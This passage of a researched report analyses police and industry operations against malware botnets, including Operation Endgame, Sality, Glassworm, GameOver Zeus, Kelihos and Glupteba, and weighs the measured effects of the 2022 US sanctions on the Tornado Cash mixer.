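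In Operation Endgame, police also act against people, which they barely managed to do with Emotet. DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation* (2024) reports four arrests in Armenia and Ukraine in the first round. Police also added eight suspects to a public list of most wanted fugitives. They then turned to the customers, using a seized database that named people who had paid Smokeloader's operator to install programs on victims' computers. *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, from Operation Endgame's own website, describes arrests, house searches and what police call "knock and talks", in which officers visit a suspect at home for a conversation. In a separate action, the authorities took several cryptocurrency exchanges offline for laundering criminals' money.

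The police also use publicity. The operation's website presents each round as a new season of a television series. Heise's *Operation Endgame 3* (2025) describes an AI-generated film in which the police mocked the criminals behind Rhadamanthys, an infostealer they had just disrupted. The police also revealed that the main suspect had access to more than 100,000 of the victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Customers who had rented Rhadamanthys might well have wondered what he was keeping for himself. The market works less well if criminals can't trust their suppliers, but nobody has measured whether this publicity has had that effect.

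The results have been mixed. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists the seven targets of the May 2025 round. Two of them, Bumblebee and TrickBot, had already been targets a year earlier, and a third, Qakbot, was also familiar. According to the campaign's website, this round was aimed partly at groups that had re-emerged after the first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports one arrest and action against 1,025 servers in November 2025, when the targets were all new. DanaBot, a target in May, had resurfaced by then, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) covers the June 2026 round, and *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*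 (Otto, 2026) covers the November round.

| Round | Targets | Servers taken down or disrupted | Arrests | What returned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | Over 100 | 4 | Bumblebee and TrickBot were targets again in May 2025 | Eurojust, DW |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, TrickBot, WarmCookie | About 300 | 20 arrest warrants | DanaBot, by November 2025 | Riehle, Operation Endgame |
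| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 1 | Not known | Infosecurity Magazine |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | None announced | StealC, by November 2026 | Eurojust |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | None | Too early to know | Otto |

German authorities also publish running totals, which *Schlag gegen Internetkriminelle* (Knauth, 2026) gives as 17 malware variants neutralised since 2024, 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million seized or frozen. The money is probably the most meaningful figure, because a gang can rent another server in minutes but can't easily replace millions of euros. The warrants matter less while suspects stay in countries that won't extradite them. The count of neutralised variants doesn't show how many came back.

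### November 2026: Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC

The latest round shows what the police have learned since Emotet and what they still can't do. Police from the United States, Canada and seven European countries took part, and Europol announced the results on 12 November.

Gootloader's operators broke into websites built with WordPress, the most widely used website software, and planted fake legal documents on them. They manipulated search engines to place these pages near the top of the results. A visitor looking for a contract template might download one of the fake documents and infect their computer. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) states that the group then sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, much as Emotet's operators had done. It links Gootloader to at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018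 and to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million.

The police took down 14 servers and 218 domain names and removed malicious code from 681 websites. In the United States the FBI had warrants to clean more than 100 servers. *235 серверов отключены одним ударом. Европол разгромил сразу три сети киберпреступников* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the Danish police cleaned infected websites. The attackers had probably entered the websites with stolen administrator passwords, and had left backdoors, hidden ways to get in again. Officers deleted the code that delivered Gootloader, closed the backdoors and left each owner a message explaining what to do next.

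That message addresses one weakness of the Emotet uninstall, because website owners learn of the break-in on the website itself rather than through an internet provider that may never pass the warning on. The owner still has to act, because an attacker with a working password can log in again after the police have finished. In June 2026 police cleaned 14,971 websites that had been spreading SocGholish, which poses as a browser update, but they counted leaked login details for 1.4 million WordPress sites, more than 90 times as many.

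Cleaning a website also does not remove malware from the computers it has already infected. The Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers and national response teams to identify infected systems and warn their owners, the method that worked so poorly against Conficker. The police did not announce a mass uninstall on the 25,000 computers.

CastleRAT, known since 2025, lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Operation Endgame took down 120 CastleRAT servers and 39 domains. *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Europol links the malware to ransomware attacks that crippled organisations' computer systems. Police are passing victims' data to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their passwords.

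The seized servers held about 6.4 million sets of stolen data. Otto describes these as the credentials of 6.4 million victims, but *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) puts the number of victims at just over 40,000, or around 160 logins each. Shutting down a server doesn't recover copies that the criminals have already sold.

StealC is the best test of the new approach, because police had attacked it only five months before. In June, police and Microsoft dismantled the servers of StealC and Amadey, a dropper often used with it, and the authorities restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency. StealC's operators rebuilt anyway. According to Martin, investigators traced the new network to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company, one that rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints. The FBI had seized Virtualine in October.

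This time the police had expected StealC to return. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports that Dutch officers had been watching continuously for new StealC servers since June. By November, they and their partners had taken down 102, of which the Dutch police took down 80. Martin and Zorz report that all 102 were taken down in a single week, but the Dutch wording suggests that the takedowns were spread over several months. If so, StealC's operators were losing servers for much of the time they were trying to rebuild.

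Carsten Meywirth, head of the BKA's cybercrime department, told reporters that anyone who rebuilds after a police action "leaves new leads that we will pursue". This is plausible, since setting up new servers requires new payments and creates new chances to make a mistake. But police must keep paying to pursue those leads, as the registries did with Conficker. No independent study has yet measured whether ransomware attacks or password thefts fell after any round of Endgame. The amount of stolen data recovered doesn't show this either, because the 27 million logins police recovered in June and the 6.4 million in November came from different malware and after different lengths of time.

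The November round brought no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures. Dutch police took unspecified investigative steps against the main suspect in the Gootloader case, who may be easier to identify than Conficker's author was. Until police arrest the people behind Gootloader and StealC, they are in the same position as Emotet's operators in the spring of 2021.

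## Sality and Glassworm: cutting off botnets that have no central server

Dutch police could keep taking down StealC's servers because StealC couldn't work without them. Sality, a botnet that appeared in 2003, had no central server to seize, and its hidden operator controlled it for more than two decades. Glassworm, which targeted software developers, used servers, but its infected machines could get the address of a replacement from a blockchain, a file-sharing network or an online calendar. The security company CrowdStrike led the technical work against both botnets in 2026, and its own accounts of the two operations are the most detailed.

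### How Sality ran without a server

Sality started as a virus. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), it attaches itself to program files and spreads when people share those files over a network or on a USB stick. The operator could gain new machines without sending emails or breaking into anything.

On its own, Sality could only install other programs. Over the years these stole passwords, sent spam and attacked websites. For the last eight years the main one was EggJagger. When a victim copies a Bitcoin or Ethereum address, EggJagger replaces it with the operator's, so the payment goes to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least 12.1 million roubles' worth of cryptocurrency, about $150,000. If the operator had kept all the cryptocurrency, it would have been worth about 147 million roubles in January 2025. Other programs that Sality installed brought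 in more money, and the botnet cost almost nothing to run. The operator also used Sality to flood a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv, on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

Most of the infected computers were behind a firewall or router that blocked incoming connections. The network therefore relied on "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet could reach. These super peers passed along the operator's programs, or lists of web addresses where the programs could be downloaded.

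Each infected machine kept a limited list of super peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they were online. Super peers that answered gained reputation on that machine's list, while those that didn't lost reputation and were eventually removed. If the police had unplugged a few hundred super peers, the other machines would have removed them from their lists and kept using the rest.

### Emptying the peer lists

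Sality's protocol had no passwords, cryptographic identities or list of approved members, so any reachable computer that gave the right replies counted as a super peer. CrowdStrike's researchers worked out those replies by reverse-engineering the malware and could then join the network as full members.

CrowdStrike used the 40-minute check to attack the lists, manipulating the exchange so that an infected machine treated its genuine super peers as invalid and deleted them. It then put its own sinkholes in their place. CrowdStrike hasn't published the exact messages it used. It started with the super peers because the operator's files travelled through them. It couldn't contact the machines behind firewalls, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole during a routine check and then emptied their lists too. A computer that is always on makes 36 rounds of checks a day, so CrowdStrike probably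 didn't have to wait long for most of these machines.

Some machines still held lists of web addresses that the operator had sent earlier, and could have downloaded new programs from those addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice says American agencies seized Sality-linked domains in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe.

The operator had no easy way to repair the protocol. Many botnet operators can send every machine a new version of the malware, but Sality was embedded in infected program files. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet. Sality already consisted of two networks, versions 3 and 4, which had the same operator but couldn't communicate with each other. That split may have resulted from the operator's last attempt to change the protocol.

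Every weakness in the protocol was permanent, as CrowdStrike concludes, but the operator could use Sality to install any program on the infected machines. An operator who saw the defenders' attack coming might have installed a different botnet on them. Defenders therefore had good reason to keep the operation secret and isolate the super peers quickly.

### Isolated but still infected

Anyone could join Sality's network, but its machines, like Conficker's, ran only programs the operator had digitally signed. CrowdStrike could therefore cut them off but couldn't send them an uninstaller.

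The infected machines therefore still need cleaning. CrowdStrike warns that any malware Sality had already installed remains active, so EggJagger can presumably still redirect a victim's payments. Sality itself can also keep infecting files without instructions. The Shadowserver Foundation is asking internet providers and national response teams to find and warn the owners. Owners and providers responded poorly to such warnings about Conficker, and there is no obvious reason to expect better this time.

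The authorities announced no arrests and haven't named the operator. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that CrowdStrike places the group in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The operator presumably still has the private keys needed to sign new programs.

*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's claim that the botnet is irrecoverable. The Record says it isn't clear whether the operator could rebuild it. CrowdStrike's claim is plausible for machines behind firewalls, because outsiders can't contact them and their peer lists no longer contain genuine peers. It is less plausible for the super peers, because anyone can still contact them, and a protocol that couldn't keep CrowdStrike out presumably can't keep the operator out. An operator who had saved the super peers' addresses might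 be able to get back onto their lists, unless the defenders keep removing the new entries. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it would prevent this.

There seem to have been no public reports of Sality's return by early December 2026. But only three months had passed, and Emotet was inactive for almost ten months before it returned.

The official accounts agree with CrowdStrike's on the main facts but add little independent evidence that the operation worked. The Department of Justice credits CrowdStrike and its partners with the sinkhole operation but gives no figures for its effect. CrowdStrike presents the operation mainly as a technical achievement, while Europol gives more weight to the role of the police. Europol's statement, relayed in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), describes a US-led operation that followed nine years in which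 Europol had helped police forces find and take down parts of Sality's infrastructure.

These accounts differ in emphasis and may all be accurate. But the evidence that the machines are isolated comes from sinkholes run by CrowdStrike, which sells security products and has an interest in the operation being seen as a success. Monthly counts from Shadowserver, a non-profit that also took part, would be better evidence, especially if they separated cleaned machines from those that had merely stopped connecting.

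### Fifteen thousand machines or eleven million addresses

CrowdStrike says the botnet had over 15,000 infected machines when the company acted. Europol says Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak, and that investigators have linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it over its lifetime.

If both figures are right, Sality had shrunk from a million machines to 15,000, a loss of more than 98 per cent, before the final operation. The earlier police work may have contributed, but people also replace old computers and install antivirus software. Nobody seems to have measured how much each mattered.

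The 11 million figure counts addresses, and one machine can use many. If 15,000 machines each received a new address every day, with no repeats, they would use about 11 million in two years. The figure could therefore come from a fairly small botnet that lasted a long time. Kapko describes it as 11 million infected devices, but the number of addresses doesn't establish how many devices were infected.

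The most useful of the three numbers for judging the operation is 15,000, because that is roughly how many machines the operator lost on 31 August. By that measure, the operation was a technical success against a botnet that had already shrunk a great deal.

### GameOver Zeus and Kelihos

Investigators had used false peer lists before. Two of the earlier cases are worth comparing because police caught one operator and not the other.

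GameOver Zeus stole from bank accounts and installed Cryptolocker, ransomware that typically demanded about two bitcoins. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes the operation against the botnet, which the US Department of Justice led under a court order and which began on 30 May 2014. If an infected machine couldn't reach any of its peers, it fell back on computing domain names to contact, as Conficker did. It computed 1,000 of them a week.

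Defenders therefore had to block both the peer-to-peer network and the fallback. They worked out the upcoming domain names and redirected them to sinkholes. They also spread a peer list that prevented the operator from adding new machines and directed infected ones to a sinkhole. At the same time, they took the operator's servers offline so he couldn't respond during the first few hours.

CrowdStrike reported more than two million quarantined machines. GameOver Zeus gave each machine an identification number, but researchers' monitoring tools had also been sending out their own, so CrowdStrike counted all the numbers sent from a single internet address as one infection. It calls the total a lower bound because infected computers can share an address.

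US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, but nobody has arrested him. In July 2014, about six weeks after the operation, the security company Malcovery found spam carrying a new version of the malware that had no peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domains. Somebody with access to the code had evidently understood that the defenders had used the peer-to-peer network against the botnet. The new version never became as important as the old one, so the operation did lasting damage to the botnet even without an arrest.

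Kelihos mainly sent spam. Its operator, Pyotr Levashov, had previously run Storm and Waledac, two botnets that researchers and Microsoft had attacked. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reports that Kelihos appeared in late 2010, shortly after Waledac ended. Defenders took down Kelihos several times, and each time Levashov rebuilt it and made it sturdier. By 2017 it was in its fifth generation, with an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 machines.

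In April 2017 police arrested Levashov before the defenders poisoned the peer lists. Infected machines could then communicate only with a sinkhole. CrowdStrike describes this as turning a peer-to-peer network into a centralised one. The sinkhole recorded 50,541 infections. Levashov later pleaded guilty in the United States, and no sixth generation of Kelihos seems to have appeared.

Kelihos is fairly good evidence that arresting the operator mattered, because he had rebuilt after every earlier takedown and didn't after this one. It doesn't show that the arrest alone would have been enough, since a partner might have taken over a working botnet. GameOver Zeus suggests that a thorough technical operation can also last while the operator is free, though its operator might have moved on to other crimes. Sality is closer to GameOver Zeus because its operator is free, and that operator now has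 good reason to be more careful next time.

### Glassworm's four channels

Sality's operator had one way to reach the infected machines besides the download addresses, while Glassworm's operators had several and chose services that would be hard to shut down.

According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), the botnet had been targeting software developers since at least early 2025. Its operators hid malware in code editor extensions and in packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers add to their programs. They also used stolen passwords to insert malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Developers are valuable targets because malware on one developer's computer can end up in software that thousands of other people install.

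Glassworm's machines got their instructions and further malware from rented servers. To find the current server, they could look in three other places:

- **Solana**, a public blockchain on which anyone can attach a short memo to a transaction. The operators wrote a server's address into the memo.
- **BitTorrent**, a file-sharing network whose directory is spread across its users' computers. The malware looked up configuration data stored under public keys that the operators had written into its code.
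- **Google Calendar**, where the titles of certain events contained an encoded path to a server.

SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* describes Solana as the main channel and the others as backups.

Enforcers can ask a hosting company to switch off a rented server, or ask Google to delete a calendar event. But no company runs the BitTorrent directory, and nobody can delete a memo from Solana. Blocking all access to Solana would also cut off its ordinary users.

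Edwards (2026), in *GlassWASM*, shows how the Solana channel works by analyzing related malware. The program requests up to 50 recent transactions involving a particular wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account, from a public Solana service. It looks for one with a memo such as "[9] dodod.lat". It removes the number, which gives the length of the text that follows, then contacts dodod.lat and runs whatever the server there sends back. The operator only has to post another memo to move to a new server. Earlier researchers had counted about 50 such changes during the Glassworm campaign.

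This is why the defenders had to disrupt all the channels at once. If they had closed only the servers and the calendar, the operators could have rented another server and posted its address on Solana, where every infected machine would have found it at the next check. Closing the channels one by one would also have warned the operators, who could have used any channel still open to send the machines a new version of the malware with different channels.

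CrowdStrike acted with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. It reports that all four channels failed together and that the infected machines now connect to an address it controls. It doesn't say how many machines were infected or name a police force or court behind the operation, although it lists "law enforcement authority" among the things that generally help such operations succeed. It presents speed as an advantage, because such strikes don't require years of judicial process. But a court would at least have left a public record of what the company was allowed to do. Without that record, or an official account like those for Sality, outsiders have to rely largely on CrowdStrike's word.

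### How did anyone neutralise a blockchain?

iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that CrowdStrike spoke of a "takeover" of several Solana wallets. iTnews asked what that meant and whether it involved capturing the private keys, which authorise transactions from a wallet, but apparently got no answer.

The old memos are still on the blockchain, but nobody had to erase them because the malware looks for recent ones. A defender who could post a newer memo could send the infected machines to a sinkhole. Someone with the wallet's private key could do that, and it might be possible without the key if Glassworm accepted memos from anyone who sent a transaction to the wallet. Either method would fit CrowdStrike's statement that infected machines now connect to a CrowdStrike address, but the company hasn't confirmed either.

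Whether the result will last depends on how CrowdStrike achieved it. A copied private key still works for its original owner, so if the operators kept theirs, they might be able to post a newer memo and take the machines back, unless CrowdStrike also changed something on the machines. If the operation relied on a careless check in the malware, the operators can fix it in the next version. Nobody has described the method, so other defenders can't learn much from it, though CrowdStrike may have good reasons to keep it from the next botnet's authors.

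CrowdStrike declined to give details of how it handled BitTorrent. iTnews infers that it used an eclipse attack, in which a defender surrounds part of a peer-to-peer network with its own machines so that requests reach only those machines. This resembles what CrowdStrike did to Sality's peer lists.

### Glupteba: what happens when the blockchain channel survives

Glupteba, an earlier botnet, shows what can happen if defenders leave such a channel open. It infected about a million Windows computers, stole passwords and used its victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. The infected machines normally received commands from ordinary servers. If those servers disappeared, the machines searched the Bitcoin blockchain for transactions from certain addresses and decrypted a new server's domain name from the attached data.

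In December 2021 Google worked with hosting companies to take down Glupteba's servers, closed accounts that the operators used to spread it, and sued two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, in New York. Google warned at the time that the Bitcoin fallback would help the botnet recover. A year later Google reported 78 per cent fewer infected machines.

But Glupteba came back. In December 2022 the security company Nozomi Networks, which had followed the botnet's Bitcoin transactions, reported a new campaign that had begun in June. The operators had also greatly increased their use of servers that hide their location through the Tor network. The operation against Glupteba reduced it for a while but left its operators with a way to recover, since a botnet can lose most of its machines and still resume work with the rest.

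According to the court's judgment of November 2022, the defendants in the lawsuit asked Google for a million dollars each, plus legal fees, in exchange for the private keys to Bitcoin addresses associated with the botnet. Google refused, and the court ruled against the defendants by default and penalised them and their lawyer for misleading the court. The offer shows how much the fallback channel was worth. Nobody could remove the transactions from Bitcoin, but a person with the keys could stop posting new ones or hand control of the channel to someone else.

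Glupteba's return supports CrowdStrike's decision not to leave the blockchain channel for later. It doesn't prove that closing that channel would have prevented the return, because Google's action against Glupteba differed from the Glassworm operation in several ways.

### Has Glassworm returned?

Glassworm had already survived the removal of its extensions from a marketplace. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had returned with 24 malicious extensions that posed as popular developer tools. The extensions used Solana to find a server, with Google Calendar as a backup. Removing extensions protected new users but left the operators free to upload more.

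On 9 and 10 June, two weeks after the May 2026 operation, a single account uploaded two malicious extensions to Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. Edwards attributes them to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence. They used the same kind of Solana memo, including the number in brackets, but a different programming language, a new wallet and a new server. When the researchers tested the server, it sent no further malware, so they couldn't establish what the attacker wanted. Open VSX removed both extensions quickly after the researchers reported them.

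The earliest memo on the new wallet dates from 23 May, three days before CrowdStrike acted, so the new campaign was probably already in preparation and not a reaction to the takedown. The campaign is also not evidence that the operators regained any of the old machines. It could even be the work of an imitator who copied the memo format, which researchers had described publicly. Most likely, the takedown cut off the existing botnet but left its developer able to start another.

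CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably in Russia, because the malware contains comments in Russian and shuts itself down on computers set up for Russia or neighbouring countries. CrowdStrike admits that both clues could be misleading, and it reports no arrests.

The June extensions also depended on identifiable companies and organisations. The memo was on a blockchain, but it pointed to an ordinary domain name whose server used Cloudflare, a large internet services company. The extensions were copies of two genuine but neglected ones, a black colour theme and an academic debugging tool, and carried the original authors' names. Microsoft's marketplace ties a publisher's name to a verified owner, so the attacker couldn't have used those names there, but Open VSX accepted them from an account whose owner had joined GitHub only days before. An identity check at that point would have been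 much easier than taking over a blockchain wallet, though it wouldn't have stopped an attacker who had stolen a real publisher's password.

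## Tornado Cash sanctions: what happened to use of the mixer

The defenders who disrupted Glassworm had to work around blockchain memos that nobody could delete. Tornado Cash was a harder case because the mixer itself ran on a blockchain. In 2020, its developers had given up the power to change its core contracts, so the US Treasury acted on the people and companies around the contracts by forbidding Americans to deal with the mixer.

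### What the Treasury did

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said the mixer had helped launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean state. Another $96 million came from the theft from the Harmony bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and $7.8 million came from the Nomad bridge, which thieves had robbed six days earlier.

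The three sums add up to about $559 million, or 8 per cent of the $7 billion headline figure. That figure looks like the value of all deposits ever made into the mixer, since Bitquery's quarterly figures for ether deposits alone add up to about $7.4 billion by the end of June 2022. A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Wu and Bear, estimated that about 70 per cent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

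The Treasury had already sanctioned one mixer, Blender, a business with operators, in May 2022. Tornado Cash was the first software protocol on the sanctions list that wasn't a legal entity, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022). The designation covered its website and 38 Ethereum addresses.

Sanctions normally freeze the target's property, as when a bank locks an account, but Tornado Cash's smart contracts kept accepting deposits and paying withdrawals. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.08 million ETH leaving the mixer while the sanctions were in force. The Treasury said the aim of sanctions was to change behaviour rather than to punish, but in this case they could change only how people behaved, not how the contracts operated.

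### Who complied

The companies closest to users reacted first. The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets* reports that within hours of the sanctions, the mixer's website was down and its GitHub page had disappeared. GitHub also suspended the account of Roman Semenov, a co-founder, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle ‘blacklists’ all Tornado Cash ETH addresses effectively freezing USDC*.

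Most people reach Ethereum through a company that passes their requests to the network. Two of the largest, Infura and Alchemy, stopped passing on requests to Tornado Cash (ForkLog, *Circle freezes USDC on Tornado Cash addresses amid U.S. sanctions*). Several wallet programs disabled the mixer's interface or displayed warnings. These measures made the mixer much less convenient, though determined users could still find another website or provider, or send commands to the contract directly.

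Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, have more power than this. They can blacklist an address in the token's own contract, which blocks all transfers of the token to or from that address, even if the user switches to another website. Circle, which issues USDC, blacklisted the sanctioned addresses at once and froze at least 75,000 USDC, most of which apparently belonged to ordinary users of the mixer.

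Tether, which issues the larger stablecoin USDT, did not freeze the sanctioned addresses. Schwartz (2022), in *Tether ignores Treasury's sanction of Tornado Cash*, found two that held about $296,000 in USDT. Tether said it would refuse transfers between its own wallets and sanctioned addresses, but was waiting for instructions from law enforcement before freezing other people's wallets. It also argued that it was not an American company and did not serve Americans. Yaya Fanusie of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Schwartz that American sanctions clearly applied to Tether anyway.

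Tether's refusal made little difference to the mixer. Bitquery found that the dollar-stablecoin pools received no deposits for two years, so USDT holders seem to have stayed away too. Liu and colleagues found that, across all the Treasury's Ethereum designations, Circle blacklisted addresses almost as soon as the Treasury published them, while Tether usually did so much later. Such delays matter because anyone can watch the blockchain and move money out before the blacklisting takes effect.

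Some exchanges, the companies where people buy cryptocurrency with ordinary money, began blocking transfers involving the sanctioned addresses. Within 48 hours, pranksters had exploited this by withdrawing small sums from the mixer and sending them, unasked, to well-known addresses, including those of exchanges and the Ethereum Foundation. Liu and colleagues calculate that 12 ETH sent this way tainted addresses holding at least nine million ETH. Blocking everyone who had received money from Tornado Cash would have meant turning away innocent recipients, and the lending service Aave did block some of them from its website.

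The relayers, who deal with the mixer every day, had more to lose. Bitquery found that three of the largest stopped within days of the designation, one of them the same day, and that seven of the ten largest never came back. Others carried on, including one that has worked without a break since July 2022, a month before the designation.

### The people who assemble Ethereum's blocks

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Specialised firms called builders choose the transactions and assemble candidate blocks. They offer these through services called relays to a proposer, whom the network has picked at random to add the next block. The proposer sees who built each block and how much it pays, but not what is in it. (The relays have nothing to do with the mixer's relayers.)

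In principle, then, a few firms could keep Tornado Cash transactions off the ledger. The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions* gives an early figure for the share of compliant blocks. Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* reports that the share had passed half by mid-October 2022.

Exclusion at those rates delayed transactions only briefly. If a random share *p* of blocks excludes a transaction, it waits 1/(1 − *p*) blocks on average. The wait is two blocks, or 24 seconds, when half the blocks exclude it, two minutes at 90 per cent, and 20 minutes at 99 per cent. Someone who plans to leave money in a mixer for weeks will hardly notice. To exclude a transaction completely, a majority of the network would have to reject other people's blocks for containing it. Haig quotes an Ethereum developer who feared this would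 happen, but it didn't.

The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions. Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* that every relay that promised to comply had let some through, although far fewer than the other relays had. When the Treasury listed new addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots' relay took two days to update its list.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, followed the 12 largest block builders until December 2023. The weekly share of blocks containing a Tornado Cash transaction, which the paper calls "non-cooperative" blocks, rose after September 2022. The paper treats the rise as evidence that builders as a whole were not excluding the mixer. But the share also depends on how many people use the mixer, and deposits were growing slowly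 over the same months.

Their more informative result concerns how builders responded to a court ruling of 17 August 2023 that upheld the designation and was later overturned on appeal. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. The ruling seems to have had more effect on them than the designation, perhaps because some had doubted until then that the sanctions applied to software, or to them.

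The sanctions had much less effect on the mixer's users than on most block builders. Among builders other than Titan and Faith, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell by about 0.8 percentage points, from only about 1%. Among all builders it fell by about 0.2 points, which could plausibly be chance. Titan, which built about a tenth of all blocks, had taken over most of the transactions that the others refused. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the mixer depended precariously on one company. But if Titan had stopped, small builders could still have included the transactions, and users would mainly have waited longer.

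Liu and colleagues found that, over the whole sanctions period, three large block builders excluded direct transactions with the mixer. One of them, rsync-builder, assembled 734,343 blocks that contained no such transactions. But these builders accepted transactions from people whose entire balance had come out of Tornado Cash. A user needed to get past the filter only once or twice, when depositing or withdrawing, and could then spend the money freely.

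Proposers took less notice of the sanctions than builders did. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that the two largest proposers, with about 40 per cent of blocks between them, accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some smaller ones never did. Blocks with such transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in fees. The New York Fed economists infer that proposers accepted them out of principle, not for money. But indifference would explain the pattern just as well, because a proposer whose software automatically takes the best offer will sometimes take one of these blocks, even if they pay less on average.

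Ethereum's developers want to make such filtering harder. They have scheduled a change for late 2026 in which a randomly chosen committee lists transactions that the next block must include. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) calculate in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* that bribing the whole committee to leave out a transaction would cost less than €2 a block, because members lose nothing by omitting it. They propose an alternative that would make prolonged exclusion about ten times as expensive.

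### How far use fell

Every study found a steep fall, but the size ranges from about 70 to 97 per cent.

| Study | What it compares | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average week on Ethereum from January 2020 to the sanctions, and from then to December 2023 | Transactions 72%, new depositing addresses 76% |
| Liu and colleagues | 966 days before the sanctions and all 957 days of them, on Ethereum | Deposits 72%, ether deposited 71%, depositing addresses 77% |
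| Cristodaro and colleagues | Activity before the sanctions and within a month of them, on three blockchains | Over 90% on each |
| Bitquery | Deposits before the sanctions and two months later, on Ethereum | About 90% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on Ethereum, immediate effect | 97% |

Most of the difference comes from the periods the researchers chose. Brownworth and colleagues averaged over all the years before the sanctions, including 2020, when few people used the mixer, and found that deposits fell 74 per cent, from 1,184 a week to 307. But use of the mixer had grown a great deal by 2022. Bitquery counted about 1,730 deposits a week in the last full quarter before the sanctions. Compared with that level, 307 is a fall of 82 per cent, and the roughly 230 a week in the last quarter of 2022 is a fall of 87 per cent.

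Use of Tornado Cash fell by roughly nine tenths at first and then partly recovered. Over the whole period, it was between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier level. Wu and Bear give no dates for their 97 per cent figure. It is so high that it probably comes from comparing very busy days with very quiet ones, and it is a poor guide to the two and a half years that followed.

The designation almost certainly caused most of the fall. It came as a surprise, since the price of TORN, the token whose holders vote on the project's affairs, peaked the day before and then dropped by 60 per cent within days. Activity fell sharply in the same week on all three blockchains that Cristodaro and colleagues studied. Two of these, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, had weaker ties to American companies than Ethereum but lost nearly as much activity. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that fear spread through wallet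 programs that serve all three.

However, none of the studies has a good comparison group. Other mixers are unsuitable because the sanctions may have frightened their users too, or sent new users to them. No one can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the arrest of a Tornado Cash developer in Amsterdam a few days later, which may have worried some users more.

The studies disagree more seriously about how much money remained in the mixer, which partly determines how well it hides its users. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ETH. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their money within 18 months and that balances kept falling even after the sanctions ended.

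Their own data contradict this. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits across the Ethereum pools they cover leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, far more than a third of what the pools had held. Bitquery's running total is similar. It fell from about 214,000 ETH to 88,000 in the summer of 2022, as users rushed to withdraw, then rose to 146,000 by March 2025. People who kept using the mixer still had other users' deposits to hide among, though fewer than before.

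### Who left and who stayed

A fall in use of 70 or 80 per cent is a success only if the people who left were criminals. Wu and Bear consider it a failure because, in their account, lawful users left to avoid the legal risk while criminals adapted.

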